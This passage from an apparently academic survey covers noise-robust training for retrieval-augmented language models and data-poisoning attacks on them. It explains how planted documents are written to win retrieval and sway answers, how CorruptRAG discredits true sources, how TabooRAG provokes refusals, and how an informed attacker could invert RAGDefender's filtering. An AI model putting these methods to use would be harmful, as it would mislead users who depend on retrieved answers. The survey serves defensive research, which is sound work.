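The third row is a reason to be cautious about RetRobust's result. Training on the top two search results gave the model practice with related passages, and its loss from those fell from 7.05 to 4.05 points. But its loss from false passages barely changed, from 7.23 to 6.94. This suggests that learning to reject related passages like the Gurnah one does little to help a model resist false ones like the Houellebecq report.

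RetRobust's result may also not be transfer from irrelevant passages to false ones. Fang and colleagues first describe the original RetRobust recipe, but then say that it differs from training on every noise type only in adding one random type per question instead of all of them. If that type could be counterfactual, their version of RetRobust was trained on some false passages, and 4.64 overstates the benefit of training on irrelevant text alone.

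RAAT's advantage over plain training on every noise type depends on the measure. A false passage lowered exact match by 0.97 points for RAAT and 0.94 for plain training on every noise type, compared with 5.37 for RetRobust and 8.63 for the model trained only on correct passages. Training on false passages seems to matter far more than RAAT's way of choosing among them. Part of the improvement may come from more training. The model trained on every noise type was given four examples per question instead of one, and its F1 with the correct passage alone rose by five points, even though that test includes no bad passage.

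Fang and colleagues also removed parts of RAAT, and one of these ablations tests transfer in the opposite direction. Without the penalty on the spread of losses, a false passage did not lower the model's F1, which went from 86.87 to 87.02. An irrelevant passage lowered it by 2.95 points, three times the drop for the model trained only on correct passages. The ablated model had been trained mostly on the difficult kinds of passage and had become worse at ignoring the easy kind. Removing the task of naming the noise type made less difference, lowering average F1 by about half a point.

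### What RAG-Bench cannot settle

All the trained models in the table are versions of one small model from 2023, and the test is easy in two ways. The input always includes the correct passage, so the models were never tested on a false passage without the true one. The test also uses questions for which Wikipedia search works well. Only about half of the Natural Questions test items passed the filter, which required two passages containing the answer.

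A larger worry is that the training and test passages came from the same procedure. A swapped answer often clashes with the rest of the passage, and a model can learn to notice the clash without learning anything about whether claims are true. Fang and colleagues plotted the model's internal states after RAAT and found that examples with counterfactual passages formed a group far from the other three groups, which lay close together. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognize false passages, but it could equally have learned to recognize edited ones. Someone who plants a document can write it from scratch, without the clashes that editing leaves.

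### From swapped names to rewritten passages

Hong and colleagues found that the context no longer fitted the new name in 27.5 per cent of a sample of their own swapped passages. In one, the founder of Victoria's Secret had become Patrick Denham, but his wife was still called Gaye Raymond.

Their method trains a model to flag altered passages while it learns to answer questions. It builds on FiD, a reader with 220 million parameters that encodes each passage separately and then writes one answer from all the encodings. A one-layer network, the discriminator, looks at each encoding and predicts whether someone has altered the passage. The training loss has three parts:

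$$L = L_{\text{qa}} + L_{\text{bce}} + L_{\text{contra}}$$

The first part rewards correct answers, and the second rewards correct yes-or-no predictions about each passage. The third compares altered with unaltered passages for the same question, so that the unaltered ones don't dominate the training because they outnumber the altered ones. The model doesn't use these predictions to remove passages. Hong and colleagues expected the training itself to change the encodings so that altered passages had less influence on the answer.

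With unaltered passages, FiD answered about 63 per cent of Natural Questions correctly with or without the discriminator. When 35 per cent of the passages were altered, it scored 30.6 per cent without the discriminator and 36.4 per cent with it. The discriminator helped, but accuracy with it still fell by about 27 points. It was almost always right when it flagged a passage, but it missed about a third of the altered ones.

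Prompting worked less well than training. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to identify the altered passages before answering. When a quarter of the passages were altered, only 32 per cent of the ones it flagged had been altered, little better than the 25 per cent expected from picking at random. Adding the trained discriminator's predictions to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in answering questions from 24.2 to 28.6 per cent at the highest noise level, but the model scored 36.8 per cent with no passages.

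In this main test, the model had already seen the same kind of false passages during training. Hong and colleagues altered the training and test passages in the same way, and they trained a separate model for each noise level so that the proportion of false passages would also match.

Their other tests changed one thing at a time. For a harder set, MacNoise, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the training passages and GPT-4 rewrote the test passages, both from the same instructions, so only the writer was new to the model. On 256 questions from Natural Questions, the discriminator improved FiD's accuracy by 1.2 to 2.3 points, or three to six questions. On TriviaQA, which the model had not trained on, it improved accuracy by 4.7 to 12.2 points. The larger gains on unfamiliar questions are odd, and with samples this small the exact sizes mean little, but the discriminator evidently didn't depend on having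 seen the same questions.

The most relevant experiment trained the discriminator on passages with swapped names and tested it on rewritten passages, and vice versa. Hong and colleagues concluded that a model needs training on both kinds to handle both. The two kinds are similar, since each changes a true passage about the right subject to support a wrong answer. If a model needs separate training for each, learning to ignore irrelevant documents should be even less likely to protect it from misleading ones.

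### Learning to label and learning to answer

*RbFT* (robust fine-tuning) also combines two training tasks, but uses an ordinary language model for both. In the first task, the model reads five documents and labels each one as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In the second, it reads a similar set and has to answer a question correctly, even if every document is bad. The training set has about 18,000 questions, and the experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

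The test documents were of the same three bad kinds as the training documents. Llama-3.2-3B wrote the false documents in both sets by generating a wrong answer and then rewriting the original documents to support it. The comparison methods had no training on these kinds of documents, so their scores are better evidence about transfer. The table gives exact match for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three question sets. In the columns marked 40%, each document had a 40 per cent chance of being replaced.

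| Method | Original documents | 40% irrelevant | 40% counterfactual | All irrelevant | All counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 43.8 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| InstructRAG | 38.0 | 32.6 | 27.7 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Corrective RAG | 39.4 | 35.7 | 30.4 | 21.9 | 13.5 |
| Astute RAG | 37.6 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| RbFT | 48.4 | 44.3 | 44.2 | 28.2 | 33.8 |

When some of the documents were false, InstructRAG, Corrective RAG and Astute RAG all scored below ordinary RAG. Much of that gap existed before any documents were replaced with false ones, so it helps to compare how far each score fell. At the 40 per cent replacement level, ordinary RAG fell 11.0 points, InstructRAG 10.3, Corrective RAG 9.0 and Astute RAG 5.4. Astute RAG, which also consults the model's own knowledge, again fell the least of the three.

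When every document was bad, Corrective RAG with Llama beat ordinary RAG by almost 15 points if the documents were irrelevant and by 4.5 if they were false. With Qwen2.5-3B, the leads were 1.5 and 2.5 points. The protection's apparent failure to carry over to false documents with Llama may therefore be due more to how badly Llama handled irrelevant text than to anything in Corrective RAG. These tests also switched off Corrective RAG's web search, its main way of finding a true document.

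RbFT's score in the last column is surprisingly high. With five documents that all supported a wrong answer, the trained model got 33.8 per cent of questions right. The original model got 26.5 per cent with no documents, and the trained one got only 28.2 per cent with irrelevant documents. The paper suggests that text on the right subject helps a model recall what it has learned, even if the text lacks the answer. Two less flattering explanations are also possible. The 3-billion-parameter model that rewrote the documents may have left in clues to the original answer. The trained model may also have learned to recognise the style of those rewrites and avoid the answers they give. Testing it on false documents from a different source would help separate these explanations.

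The ablation shows that recognizing a false document and answering well despite it are partly separate skills. One version of Llama was trained to label all the kinds of bad document, but was trained to answer questions only with the original search results. When 40 per cent of the documents were false, it scored 41.3 per cent, compared with 44.2 for the full method. When all of them were false, it scored 22.7, compared with 33.8 for the full method and 30.3 for a version trained to answer but not to label. If a true document is available, a model trained to spot the false ones does nearly as well as one trained with the full method. Without a true document, the model has to answer from memory, which seems to require separate training.

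### Bad questions instead of bad documents

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) deals with questions that contain a mistake by the user. Someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours will tend to get pages that say it does, because those pages resemble the question. The paper's method, CoRM-RAG, trains a reranker, a model that reorders search results before the language model reads them. The reranker is meant to favour documents that lead to the right answer even when the question is misleading.

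For training, a language model rewrote each question in several ways. Some versions contained a false premise about a name, such as a question about the Mona Lisa that assumes Michelangelo painted it. Others contained a false belief about the subject, as in "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" The rest had an irrelevant sentence tacked on, such as a fact about the eyes of the mantis shrimp. A document's score is the share of the K rewritten questions that a teacher model answers correctly with that document:

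$$s_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[M(\tilde{x}^{(k)}, d) = y\big]$$

where M is the teacher, x̃^(k) is the k-th rewritten question, d is the document and y is the correct answer. The reranker learns to predict this score. That is a better training signal than the one behind Corrective RAG's grader, which only had to recognize text from the right article. The false Houellebecq report would match the question perfectly, but it should score close to zero because it leads the teacher to the wrong name.

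In both training and testing, the researchers altered only the questions and left the documents, which were all search results, unchanged. The test questions contained the same three kinds of distortion as the training questions, but GPT-4o wrote the distortions instead of Qwen3-32B. On the test questions, CoRM-RAG reached 52.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.9 per cent for a standard reranker and 46.5 per cent for Self-RAG.

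Liu and colleagues then left out one kind of distortion at a time, keeping the amount of training data the same. This design can test whether training on one kind of distortion helps with another, although the distortions here are in questions rather than documents. Without false premises in training, accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 50.2 to 45.4 per cent, while accuracy on questions with an irrelevant sentence hardly changed. Without false beliefs in training, accuracy on questions with false beliefs fell from 53.5 to 45.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning to filter out irrelevant noise does not teach a model to detect false assumptions.

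The result is stronger than that summary suggests, because the reranker that had never seen a false premise had still trained on false beliefs. These are much closer to false premises than a remark about shrimp is, yet they didn't fully make up for the missing training. The incomplete versions probably kept part of the benefit despite the drop of five to eight points, since the standard reranker scored 40.9 across all three kinds of question.

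TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the only unfamiliar kind of test. CoRM-RAG scored 47.0 per cent on it, 11.5 points above the standard reranker. Much of that lead may come from better ranking in general rather than from transfer, because CoRM-RAG was already 7.8 points ahead on the ordinary Natural Questions. It had trained on Natural Questions, while the standard reranker had trained on Bing queries. Self-RAG, without any of this training, scored 45.6 per cent on TruthfulQA.

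### A recent method without false documents

The document categories used in training limit what a model can learn to reject. *ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. The models practise three tasks: deciding whether a question needs a search, labelling the retrieved documents, and answering. A scheduler chooses which task to practise next, favouring the one whose reward has recently changed the most.

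ARMOR labels documents "golden", "inconsequential" or "irrelevant". It takes these labels from *Magic Mushroom* but leaves out that project's category for false passages. Several researchers worked on both projects. A golden document directly supports the answer. The Houellebecq report doesn't fit any of the three labels, but it most resembles a golden document.

ARMOR did very well on the documents it was built for. In a test with five documents per question, it still scored 69 per cent for correctness when 80 per cent of the documents were noise. One example asks when Ole Rynning's father was born. The search returned documents with the son's birth year, 1809, but ARMOR ignored them and found the father's, 1778. The year 1809 is a plausible wrong answer, but as with the Gurnah passage, the text itself shows that it is wrong, because the documents state that the date belongs to the son.

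ARMOR lost much of its lead when tested on HotpotQA, even though the questions were the only thing that had changed from training. The Qwen3-1.7B version beat IRCoT, the strongest competing method on average, by 28.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which it had trained on, but by only 2.3 on HotpotQA. The version based on Llama-3.2-3B kept more of its advantage, with leads of 16.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 6.8 on HotpotQA.

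ARMOR might still help against false documents by discouraging needless searches, since a model that answers from memory never reads them. The model earns a reward of 0.5 for skipping the search when it already knows the answer and loses 0.5 for searching needlessly. This would help only with questions the model can answer unaided, and Wang and colleagues did not test it with false text.

### Stronger models

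Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, argue that newer models cope with bad documents by themselves, so elaborate training may be unnecessary. They fine-tuned a range of models in up to eight ways. Some vary the training documents, using correct passages, the top search result, a random result for the same question, a passage retrieved for another question, or RetRobust's mix. Others change the loss, as RAAT does.

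Averaged over four question sets, the best recipe beat the worst by 11.1 points of exact match on Llama-2-7B and by 7.8 points on Llama-3-8B. The headline figures show a larger decline, with the relative gap on Natural Questions falling from 21.9 per cent for Llama-2 to 7.9 per cent for Llama-3. But the Llama-3 figure leaves out the worst recipe, which used only questions with a correct passage among the search results. Including that recipe raises the gap to 26 per cent.

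The ranking of the training methods is more persuasive. On Llama-3-8B, training on the top search result gave the best average, 49.2 per cent, and training on a random pick from the results gave 48.3. RetRobust scored 47.8 and RAAT 44.3. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found when they retrained RetRobust on Llama 3. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra terms in a loss like RAAT's may hinder a model that is already robust. The penalty on the spread of losses could have this effect, since it slightly rewards the model for doing worse on easy inputs.

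None of these tests inserted a false document. The models always received the top five passages from a search of Wikipedia, so the tests couldn't measure RAAT's distinguishing skill, resistance to false documents. RAAT may have scored four points below random picks because it trades some accuracy for that resistance. The finding supports simpler training for systems that search reliable collections, but it doesn't show how a strong model would handle the Houellebecq report.

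Ding and colleagues also looked for reasons why newer models need less help. They measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the words of its answer. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B was slightly more confident in its wrong answers to HotpotQA (95.8 per cent) than in its right ones (93.8 per cent). Llama-3-8B was more confident in its right answers (97.5 per cent) than in its wrong ones (91.3 per cent). A model that is more confident when it is right should be better at falling back on its own knowledge when a passage is useless. This may not help against a passage that clearly states a wrong answer, because copying a clear statement can also produce high confidence.

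In RAG-Bench's tests of models without special training, an irrelevant passage lowered the F1 score of Llama-2-7B by 9.4 points and that of Llama-2-70B, which is ten times the size, by only 1.4. A counterfactual passage lowered their scores by 13.8 and 7.5 points. The larger model therefore avoided most of the harm from irrelevant text but less than half of the harm from false text. GPT-3.5, the strongest of the untrained models, lost 1.7 points to an irrelevant passage and 5.0 to a false one. A test with only irrelevant passages would have made the larger Llama look nearly immune to bad documents. These models are old, and current ones may do much better on both kinds of passage.

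## Experiments that attack noise-robust systems

In most experiments so far, researchers produced false documents in bulk and gave them directly to the model. Security researchers instead write documents to change particular answers, add them to the collection the system searches, and count how often the attack works. Several teams have attacked noise-robust methods this way.

### What a planted document has to do

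PoisonedRAG, the starting point for much of this work, rests on two conditions. Let D be the collection, Γ the planted documents, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) the documents that the system retrieves for question Q. Zou and colleagues require each planted document P to satisfy

$$P \in \mathcal{E}(Q;\, D \cup \Gamma) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q;\, P) = R$$

where R is the attacker's answer. The retrieval condition, on the left, gets the document into the model's input. Under the generation condition, on the right, the model has to give the attacker's answer when P is its only document. A document that convinces the model alone is more likely to convince it alongside others.

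Neither condition is enough by itself. On Natural Questions, documents that met only the retrieval condition filled every place in the search results but produced the attacker's answer for just 3 per cent of questions. Documents written only for the generation condition took about half of the places and produced the attacker's answer for 69 per cent of questions, compared with 97 per cent for documents written for both.

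Corrective RAG and Self-RAG check whether a document matches the question and supports the answer. These checks are nearly the same as the attacker's two conditions, so a document that meets both conditions should pass.

The 97 per cent comes from a very hard test, in which Zou and colleagues planted five documents for each of 100 questions and the system retrieved five documents per question. On average, 96 per cent of the retrieved documents were planted, so the model usually saw no true one. In another test, they fixed how many of the five retrieved documents were planted. The attack succeeded on 48 per cent of questions with one planted document, 76 per cent with two, 84 per cent with three, 90 per cent with four and 100 per cent with five.

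### Self-RAG and Corrective RAG under attack

The same attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time against Self-RAG and 78 per cent against Corrective RAG on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, the rates were 87 and 76 per cent respectively, compared with 99 per cent for plain RAG. On MS MARCO, they were 73 and 74 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for plain RAG.

These gaps are evidence of protection only if the systems are otherwise alike. The plain system used PaLM 2, an older Google model, whereas Self-RAG is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. But plain RAG was about as easy to attack when it used Llama 2. Attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the 7-billion-parameter version and 95 per cent with the 13-billion one, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain Self-RAG's lower rate. A bigger problem is that Zou and colleagues reported attack success for the two methods but not accuracy,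 so the fifth of replies in which the attack failed could have been correct answers, refusals or different mistakes.

In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) ran PoisonedRAG against three designs with the same retriever and the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and recorded accuracy. BlendedRAG changes only the search step, so it is the closest of the three to plain RAG. REPLUG gives the model one passage at a time and combines the predictions. Planted passages outnumbered the others six to one. The table gives the attack success rate, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

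| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendedRAG | 89 (21) | 94 (18) | 87 (26) |
| REPLUG | 76 (35) | 81 (22) | 66 (43) |
| Self-RAG | 73 (7) | 62 (33) | 57 (31) |

Self-RAG gave the attacker's answer less often than BlendedRAG on every question set. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO it also gave more correct answers, so some of the protection is real. On Natural Questions it was correct only 7 per cent of the time, a third as often as BlendedRAG, so its lower attack success rate there does not help users.

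REPLUG also did better than BlendedRAG, although it does not assess relevance or support. Both REPLUG and Self-RAG process passages separately, which may explain part of Self-RAG's advantage. If so, less of that advantage comes from Self-RAG's training to recognize useful passages.

Some attacks failed because of flaws in the planted documents. Zou and colleagues describe a document meant to make the system misidentify the acetate ion as sulfate. The document also included the ion's usual name, acetate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer. A more careful attacker would avoid such mistakes, so attacks could succeed more often than they did in these tests.

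### RAG Security Bench

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 attacks and seven defences on one system so that the defences can be compared fairly. In this benchmark, called RAG Security Bench, GPT-4o-mini answers from five retrieved documents. Each type of attack has its own 100 questions, chosen so that the system doesn't give the attacker's answer before the attack. GPT-4o-mini also judges the replies, and the scores are averages over five runs.

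Each attack is designed to make the system give a chosen wrong answer, refuse to answer a chosen question, or refuse to answer every question that contains a certain word or phrase. The table shows results for six attacks on Natural Questions, again with attack success first and correct answers in brackets. The PoisonedRAG row is for an attacker who has no access to the retriever.

| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | Astute RAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
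|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer: PoisonedRAG | 62 (27) | 57 (39) | 58 (39) | 31 (43) | 5 (68) |
| Wrong answer: CorruptRAG | 88 (4) | 62 (37) | 69 (23) | 26 (46) | 4 (70) |
| Wrong answer: hidden instruction | 94 (2) | 41 (54) | 42 (42) | 28 (39) | 3 (72) |
| Refusal: hidden instruction | 85 (15) | 7 (79) | 8 (78) | 53 (42) | 1 (75) |
| Refusal: text written by a language model | 87 (13) | 0 (78) | 1 (73) | 11 (78) | 1 (74) |
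| Refusal of any question with a trigger phrase | 99 (1) | 4 (71) | 8 (67) | 49 (40) | 2 (67) |

InstructRAG and Astute RAG did little to stop PoisonedRAG. They lowered its success rate by five and four percentage points respectively, but differences that small could be chance with only 100 questions. Both methods raised accuracy under attack by 12 points, mostly because fewer replies gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. The system still gave the attacker's answer to more than half of the questions.

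This seems to conflict with the tests by Quan and colleagues, in which Astute RAG cut PoisonedRAG's success by more than half. The two studies used different models and different numbers of planted documents. Quan and colleagues planted one document among ten, whereas in RAG Security Bench planted documents filled 96 per cent of the five places for retrieved documents. Astute RAG considers how many passages agree, and in RAG Security Bench nearly five passages supported the attacker's answer, compared with a single passage from the model's memory.

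RobustRAG halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, even though RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't apply when most of the documents are planted. About a quarter of RobustRAG's replies gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. Rewording the question before the search made no difference, and two statistical filters for abnormal text lowered the success rate by at most two percentage points.

InstructRAG cut CorruptRAG's success rate by 26 points and Astute RAG cut it by 19, but both still gave the attacker's answer more often than under PoisonedRAG. Both methods helped more when the planted document contained an instruction to give a certain answer. An instruction is not evidence about the question, so a model that has to explain which documents help, or compare them with its own knowledge, may be more likely to ignore it.

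### Documents planted to cause refusals

The noise-robust methods worked well against most attempts to make the system refuse to answer. When a language model wrote the planted text, the attack's success rate fell from 87 per cent to zero with InstructRAG and 1 per cent with Astute RAG. Accuracy rose from 13 per cent to 78 per cent and 73 per cent respectively, so both methods replaced most of the refusals with correct answers.

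One explanation is that such documents act like useless text. Suppose the documents retrieved for the Nobel question state only that the records are incomplete and nobody can name the winner. They give no alternative to the correct answer, Ernaux. A model that looks for helpful documents can ignore them, as it would ignore the gardening tip, and answer from a remaining true document or its parametric knowledge. If this explanation is right, protection against irrelevant text did transfer to one kind of planted document.

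The change of prompt may have mattered as well. Ordinary RAG prompts, such as the one Zou and colleagues used, often tell the model to say "I don't know" if the documents lack the answer. InstructRAG and Astute RAG instead use prompts that ask for reasoning and then an answer, which could prevent refusals even if the model became no better at judging documents. RobustRAG, which explicitly allows "I don't know" for each passage, did much worse against hidden instructions to refuse. The benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

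If uselessness is the explanation, the methods should have more trouble with a document that gives the model a reason to refuse. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an attack, TabooRAG. It plants one document per question that makes an answer seem physically dangerous, socially harmful or legally restricted. The model's safety training then leads it to refuse a harmless question.

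Li and colleagues tested nine models, most of them newer than those in RAG Security Bench. On Natural Questions, two older refusal attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 5.6 and 21.5 per cent of questions, while TabooRAG succeeded on 76.3 per cent. Across all nine models, TabooRAG's success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 62 to 81 per cent. Another older attack, which presents its instruction to refuse as a safety warning, succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 88 per cent of HotpotQA questions. Newer models have therefore become good at ignoring some crude refusal attacks without any special method, but attacks that give a plausible reason to refuse still work on them.

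One defence in these tests resembles a noise-robust method because it removes retrieved passages that are not relevant enough to the question. It lowered TabooRAG's success rate with GPT-5.2 from 76 to 71 per cent on Natural Questions, from 69 to 67 on MS MARCO and from 95 to 79 on HotpotQA. The planted documents are relevant by design, so a relevance filter can't reliably single them out. A second check on each refusal changed little because the planted document gave a believable reason to refuse. A classifier trained to spot fake news lowered the rate to 54 per cent on Natural Questions but hardly helped on MS MARCO.

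TabooRAG also kept most of its success when Li and colleagues placed all the known correct documents for a question in the model's input. This makes sense because a document confirming that Ernaux won the prize doesn't address a false warning that naming her is illegal. They didn't test InstructRAG or Astute RAG, so we don't know whether the near-zero rates in RAG Security Bench would hold against such an attack.

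### TrustRAG

Every attack in RAG Security Bench that aimed at a wrong answer succeeded least often against TrustRAG, between 3 and 6 per cent of the time. TrustRAG first groups the retrieved documents by vector similarity and removes those that are suspiciously alike, because documents written to promote the same answer tend to resemble each other. The language model then writes down relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining documents, discards information that seems unreliable, and answers from the rest.

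TrustRAG's second stage is close to Astute RAG, against which PoisonedRAG still succeeded 58 per cent of the time. Removing similar documents therefore probably accounts for most of TrustRAG's advantage. This step works best when the attacker plants several documents, as the benchmark's attackers did. On HotpotQA, the documents planted for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG filled all five places, so there must have been five per question, even though CorruptRAG was meant to need only one.

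A lone planted document has no near-copies, so the second stage has to catch it. In Dahal and Xiong's test, with one planted passage per question, TrustRAG cut clear endorsements of the attacker's answer by about two thirds, less than the fall from 62 to 5.

RAG Security Bench also incidentally measures how much the defences lower accuracy on clean search results. One of its attacks, Phantom, failed completely on Natural Questions because the system never retrieved the planted documents, so the defences were in effect working on clean results. Accuracy was 99 per cent without a defence, 98 with InstructRAG, 95 with Astute RAG, 84 with RobustRAG and 82 with TrustRAG. An operator would have to weigh TrustRAG's protection against a loss of 17 percentage points on questions that nobody has attacked.

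### Adding correct documents

In the ordinary Natural Questions collection, the top five search results usually include only one document with the correct answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues made two larger versions by adding correct documents on the target questions, and tested the attacks with no other defence in place. For each version of the collection, the table shows the attack success rate and, in brackets, the share of retrieved documents that were planted, both in per cent. CorruptRAG has two forms, one that fills in a fixed template and one that a language model rewrites as fluent prose.

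| Attack | Original collection | Some correct documents added | Many added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62 (96) | 11 (48) | 3 (19) |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89 (86) | 14 (7) | 0 (0) |
| CorruptRAG, fluent | 88 (95) | 50 (40) | 20 (17) |

The new documents helped partly by pushing planted ones out of the top five. This was the main reason the template version of CorruptRAG became far less effective, as its texts rarely reached the model once the new documents were added.

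They also gave the model evidence against the planted documents that remained. In the middle column, about half of the documents retrieved under PoisonedRAG were still planted, yet the attack succeeded on only 11 per cent of questions. In the test by Zou and colleagues, it succeeded on 76 to 84 per cent when two or three of the five documents were planted. The two tests used different models and scoring rules, but they also differed in the documents around the planted ones. Ordinary search results often lack the correct answer, so they often can't contradict a false one.

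This also explains why retrieving more documents is a weak defence. When Zou and colleagues increased the number retrieved to 50, about one in ten of them planted, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 41 per cent of HotpotQA questions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions collection stayed effective however many documents the system retrieved, because the extra ones were mostly irrelevant.

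Adding correct documents is harder in practice than in an experiment. An operator has to guess which questions an attacker will choose and know the answers. Thousands of pages report who won the Nobel Prize, but only one document may correctly state a company's refund policy.

### A single planted document

The fluent version of CorruptRAG still succeeded on half of the questions after the first round of additions, with fewer planted documents in the top five than PoisonedRAG. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed CorruptRAG expecting attackers to be outnumbered, and their tests in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* allowed only one planted document per question. Under that limit, with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 69 per cent of questions and the two versions of CorruptRAG on 95 and 97 per cent.

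Adding correct documents reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG still succeeded 80 or 81 per cent of the time. PoisonedRAG states a false answer, which the model weighs against the true documents, so more true documents make it less convincing. CorruptRAG describes the sources that give the correct answer as outdated. If the model believes that, it will see five reports naming Ernaux as repeating the same old mistake.

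Zhang, Chen and colleagues also asked a language model to detect planted documents. It caught 95 per cent of those that contained a hidden instruction, but only 10 per cent of CorruptRAG's documents. In the CorruptRAG test it also flagged 20 per cent of the harmless documents, twice the rate for planted ones. A warning in the prompt against instructions inside documents had almost no effect on CorruptRAG, whose documents contain no instructions.

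### Newer models and other designs

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so later models may resist better. RAG Security Bench tested ten models and found all of them vulnerable, although Anthropic's Claude resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer.

In May 2026, Korn compared four ways of organizing a RAG system around GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model. The test used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which a search returned a correct document in the top ten. Each question had one planted document, either a plain false passage or the fluent version of CorruptRAG. The attack success rates in the table cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the planted document.

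| System | How it reads documents | Correct without attack | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | Ten passages in one input | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Debate | One copy of the model per passage; the copies then discuss their answers | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Agent | The model searches as often as it likes | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | The model writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

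Plain RAG with the newer model gave the attacker's answer to four out of five questions it could otherwise answer, even though the input usually also contained correct evidence. Better models alone had not removed the problem. System design made a difference of almost 58 points, far more than InstructRAG or Astute RAG made against CorruptRAG in RAG Security Bench.

The agent resisted plain false passages on about 85 per cent of questions, presumably because further searches turned up other sources that agreed with each other. CorruptRAG's passages say that other sources are out of date, which makes agreement among those sources less useful to the model. This attack nearly tripled the attacker's success rate.

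The recursive system did best, but its task was easier because the planted document competed with about 2,600 passages instead of nine. Korn can't separate the effect of this dilution from that of better reasoning. The debate system's results are hard to interpret because it gave no definite answer to 41 per cent of questions even without an attack, and because Korn's version differed from the original.

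Some systems avoid planted documents by searching less. FLARE searches only when the model seems unsure of what to write next, and in RAG Security Bench it was much harder to attack than systems that always search. Searching less helps only with questions the model can answer from memory. Tran and colleagues, who surveyed attacks and defences in 2026, consider it an open question whether newer designs reduce the danger or only change how people attack.

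### Attackers who know the defence

Korn's attacker didn't know which system would read the planted document. A document written to mislead the recursive system might succeed more than 24 per cent of the time, and most of the other low success rates in these experiments might also be higher if the attacks were tailored to the system being tested.

Kim and colleagues tested their defence, RAGDefender, against attackers who knew about it. RAGDefender splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and uses the cluster sizes and a count of shared keywords to estimate how many passages are planted. It then removes that many, starting with those that most resemble other passages. The attackers tried to make their passages less alike by varying the wording, the sentence structure or both. On MS MARCO, with twice as many planted passages as others, these attacks succeeded on 5 to 15 per cent of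 questions. Against RobustRAG, they succeeded on 73 to 80 per cent, as expected when most of the passages are planted.

These attackers still planted many passages. Under RAGDefender's published rules, a lone false passage could be far more dangerous. Suppose the system retrieves four similar reports that Ernaux won the prize and one that names Houellebecq. If more than half of the passages share the main keywords, RAGDefender treats the larger cluster as planted and sets the number of passages to remove at four. It would then remove the four that most resemble each other, which are the true reports, and leave only the false one. Kim and colleagues always planted at least as many passages as there were other passages. In their Natural Questions tests, the other passages were one correct passage and four unhelpful ones, so true reports never formed a large cluster.

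RobustRAG's guarantee already accounts for fully informed attackers, and Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel against partly informed ones. None of the attacks described here on Self-RAG, Corrective RAG, InstructRAG, Astute RAG or TrustRAG was designed to get around the method it targeted. None of these experiments attacked RetRobust or RAAT.

The missing tests matter little for the wrong-answer results of InstructRAG and Astute RAG, because PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG already succeed against these systems on more than half of the questions, and an attacker who knows the method can still use them. The missing tests matter much more for TrustRAG's 5 per cent and for the near-zero rates against refusal attacks. An attacker who knew how TrustRAG works could plant one document instead of five, and an attacker who knew that a model ignores unhelpful text could give the model a reason to refuse,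 as TabooRAG does.

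## Experiments with misinformation that people wrote

People who publish misleading text rarely write the plain false statements found in counterfactual documents. Someone on a web forum may repeat a rumour, quote only part of a statistic, or draw a wrong conclusion from a true fact.

### Political claims and Reddit posts

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (*Worse than Zero-shot?*, 2025) built RAGuard, a test in which a system checks claims using posts from the discussion site Reddit. They argue that earlier tests make RAG systems look better than they are, because those tests use either documents known to contain the answer or noise that researchers added. The Reddit posts contain errors and half-truths that nobody wrote for an experiment.

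GPT-4 labelled each post as supporting, misleading or unrelated, according to the post's effect on the model. A supporting post pushes the model towards the right verdict. A misleading post pushes it towards the wrong one, even if every sentence in the post is true. An unrelated post does neither.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight language models. When the retrieved posts could be misleading, each model judged claims less accurately than it did with no posts at all (the "zero-shot" setting in the paper's title). Cao and colleagues found much less harm from retrieval when models searched Wikipedia, so the choice of document collection seems to matter a great deal.

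Human annotators consistently did better than the models, but there were only four of them. The labelling probably helped them too, because posts were labelled misleading if they had misled GPT-4, and such posts may not mislead a person. A fairer comparison would also include posts chosen because they had misled people.

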